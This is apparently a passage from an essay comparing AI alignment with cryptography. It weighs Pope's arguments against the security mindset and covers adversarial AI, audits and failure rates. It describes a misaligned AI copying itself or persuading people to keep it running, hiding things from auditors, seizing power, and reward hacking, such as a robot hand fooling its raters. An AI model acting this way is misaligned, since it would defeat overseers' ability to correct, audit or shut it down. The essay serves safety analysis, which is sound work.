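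Repairs differ in much the same way. A company can replace a broken cipher, but it can't take back messages an eavesdropper has already recorded. OpenAI could restore the previous version of its model because the flattering version did nothing to prevent this. A more capable system might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to keep it running. So an ordinary alignment failure may well be easier to spot and undo than a cryptographic one, but the worst kind might be impossible to undo.

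The tester found ways to permanently rule out only about 80% of flaws in web applications, often by taking a dangerous tool away from programmers. AI researchers would probably not accept many such restrictions.

### Whether anything is looking for the flaw

A hidden flaw is much less dangerous if nothing is looking for it. Cryptographers assume that somebody always is, so they habitually ask how a thing could be made to fail, which Schneier calls the *security mindset*. One of his examples is a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He saw that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police to claim them as his own.

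The Arbital article argues that AI developers need the same habit. An engineer building a bridge has to find one design that stays up, while a cryptographer's design has to withstand every attack her opponents can find. Surviving every attack so far doesn't prove that the design will survive the next one.

Pope thinks the comparison misleads people about the main task, which is training an AI to have good values. A computer defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But he argues that a training method that produces good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, doesn't adapt to defeat the method. Users do attack chatbots, but Pope thinks the chatbots themselves aren't trying to break their own rules.

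An attacker's search for flaws matters more than the attacker's intentions. Gradient descent has no intentions, but it does search, pushing a model towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. This is how a simulated robot hand learned to fool its raters without intending to.

The Arbital article gives a neater example. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. But an AI that was good at finding ways to score highly could do better by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The data would look random at first, then compress to almost nothing once the key was revealed.

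The trained model might also be an adversary. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* points out that a faulty ordinary program usually does something stupid or stops working. An AI that isn't quite what its developers wanted might instead pursue some other goal very effectively, against their wishes.

Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he argues that this AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't interfere with the search for a good training method. He prefers methods that don't create hostile systems to defences strong enough to hold one, which he thinks are probably impossible. His opponents largely agree. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* calls it silly to build a powerful adversary, and the first line of defence in the Arbital article is an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. The article's proposed test is whether the AI would harm people if it knew everything and could do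 anything. Pope describes his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, as being about how hard it is to avoid creating hostile systems.

His objection applies much better to methods that train an AI than to methods that check one. An audit examines a finished model, and if that model is hiding something, it is working against the auditors. Developers need audits because training may have gone wrong, so an audit that works only when training went right is of little use.

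Pope also warns against borrowing intuitions from other fields, because results in machine learning often surprise people both inside and outside it. He makes an exception for child-rearing, because people do raise children with decent values and nobody would want parenting advice based on the security mindset.

This is a reasonable point, but his own comparison of people and AI systems weakens it. He compares the human genome to an AI's training code, and the connections in a brain to the network's weights. Parents don't have to design the genome. They start with a learning process that already tends to produce people, and they influence only what it learns. AI developers have to write the training code too, and many of their mistakes could be there.

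### Perfect or good enough

One forged message was enough to break OCB2, because anyone could repeat the trick. Pope argues that values don't have to meet that standard. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He thinks it matters more whether a person or an AI avoids such situations. He also thinks it is far easier to build an AI that wants to avoid being manipulated than one that can't be manipulated. ChatGPT and GPT-4 already seemed to him to have a weak preference for avoiding manipulation.

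His evidence for that last claim is what the chatbots said when he asked them. A model that has learned to give agreeable answers would probably say the same thing however it later behaved, so this shows little about how it would behave under attack. Still, the general point about people stands, and machines can also be useful without being perfect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that image-recognition systems can be reliable enough for real use even though people can fool them with pictures that wouldn't fool a human. AI systems with strange motives might likewise be safe enough. But the essay also calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power.

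Whether 99% is good enough depends on what the figure counts. Suppose it is the share of training runs that produce an AI with good values. If developers train 100 powerful systems and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Suppose instead that every system behaves well in 99% of its decisions. A system that makes a million decisions a day would make 10,000 bad ones. That might be tolerable if the bad decisions only led to clumsy emails, but it would be intolerable if a single one could do permanent harm. Pope's figure doesn't distinguish these cases.

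People also have different weaknesses, so a trick that corrupts one official may fail on a colleague. Millions of copies of one model would all share the same weakness, just as every system that uses a cryptographic primitive is exposed to its flaws.

### The premise that bears the most weight

The argument requires only a few good cases in which experts searched and serious flaws survived, and OCB2 and SIKE are good enough. Alignment schemes plausibly get no better review, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because review as good as SIKE's might still miss a flaw for eleven years.

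The argument depends mostly on the other half of the third step, that an alignment scheme may have to hold against a capable adversary. Without an adversary, a hidden flaw that mattered in one case in a thousand might cause trouble only about that often. A capable system trying to get around the scheme would look for that case and make it happen. The history of cryptography can't show whether AI systems will do this, because cryptographers assume there is an attacker. Evidence for this premise has to come from the AI systems themselves.
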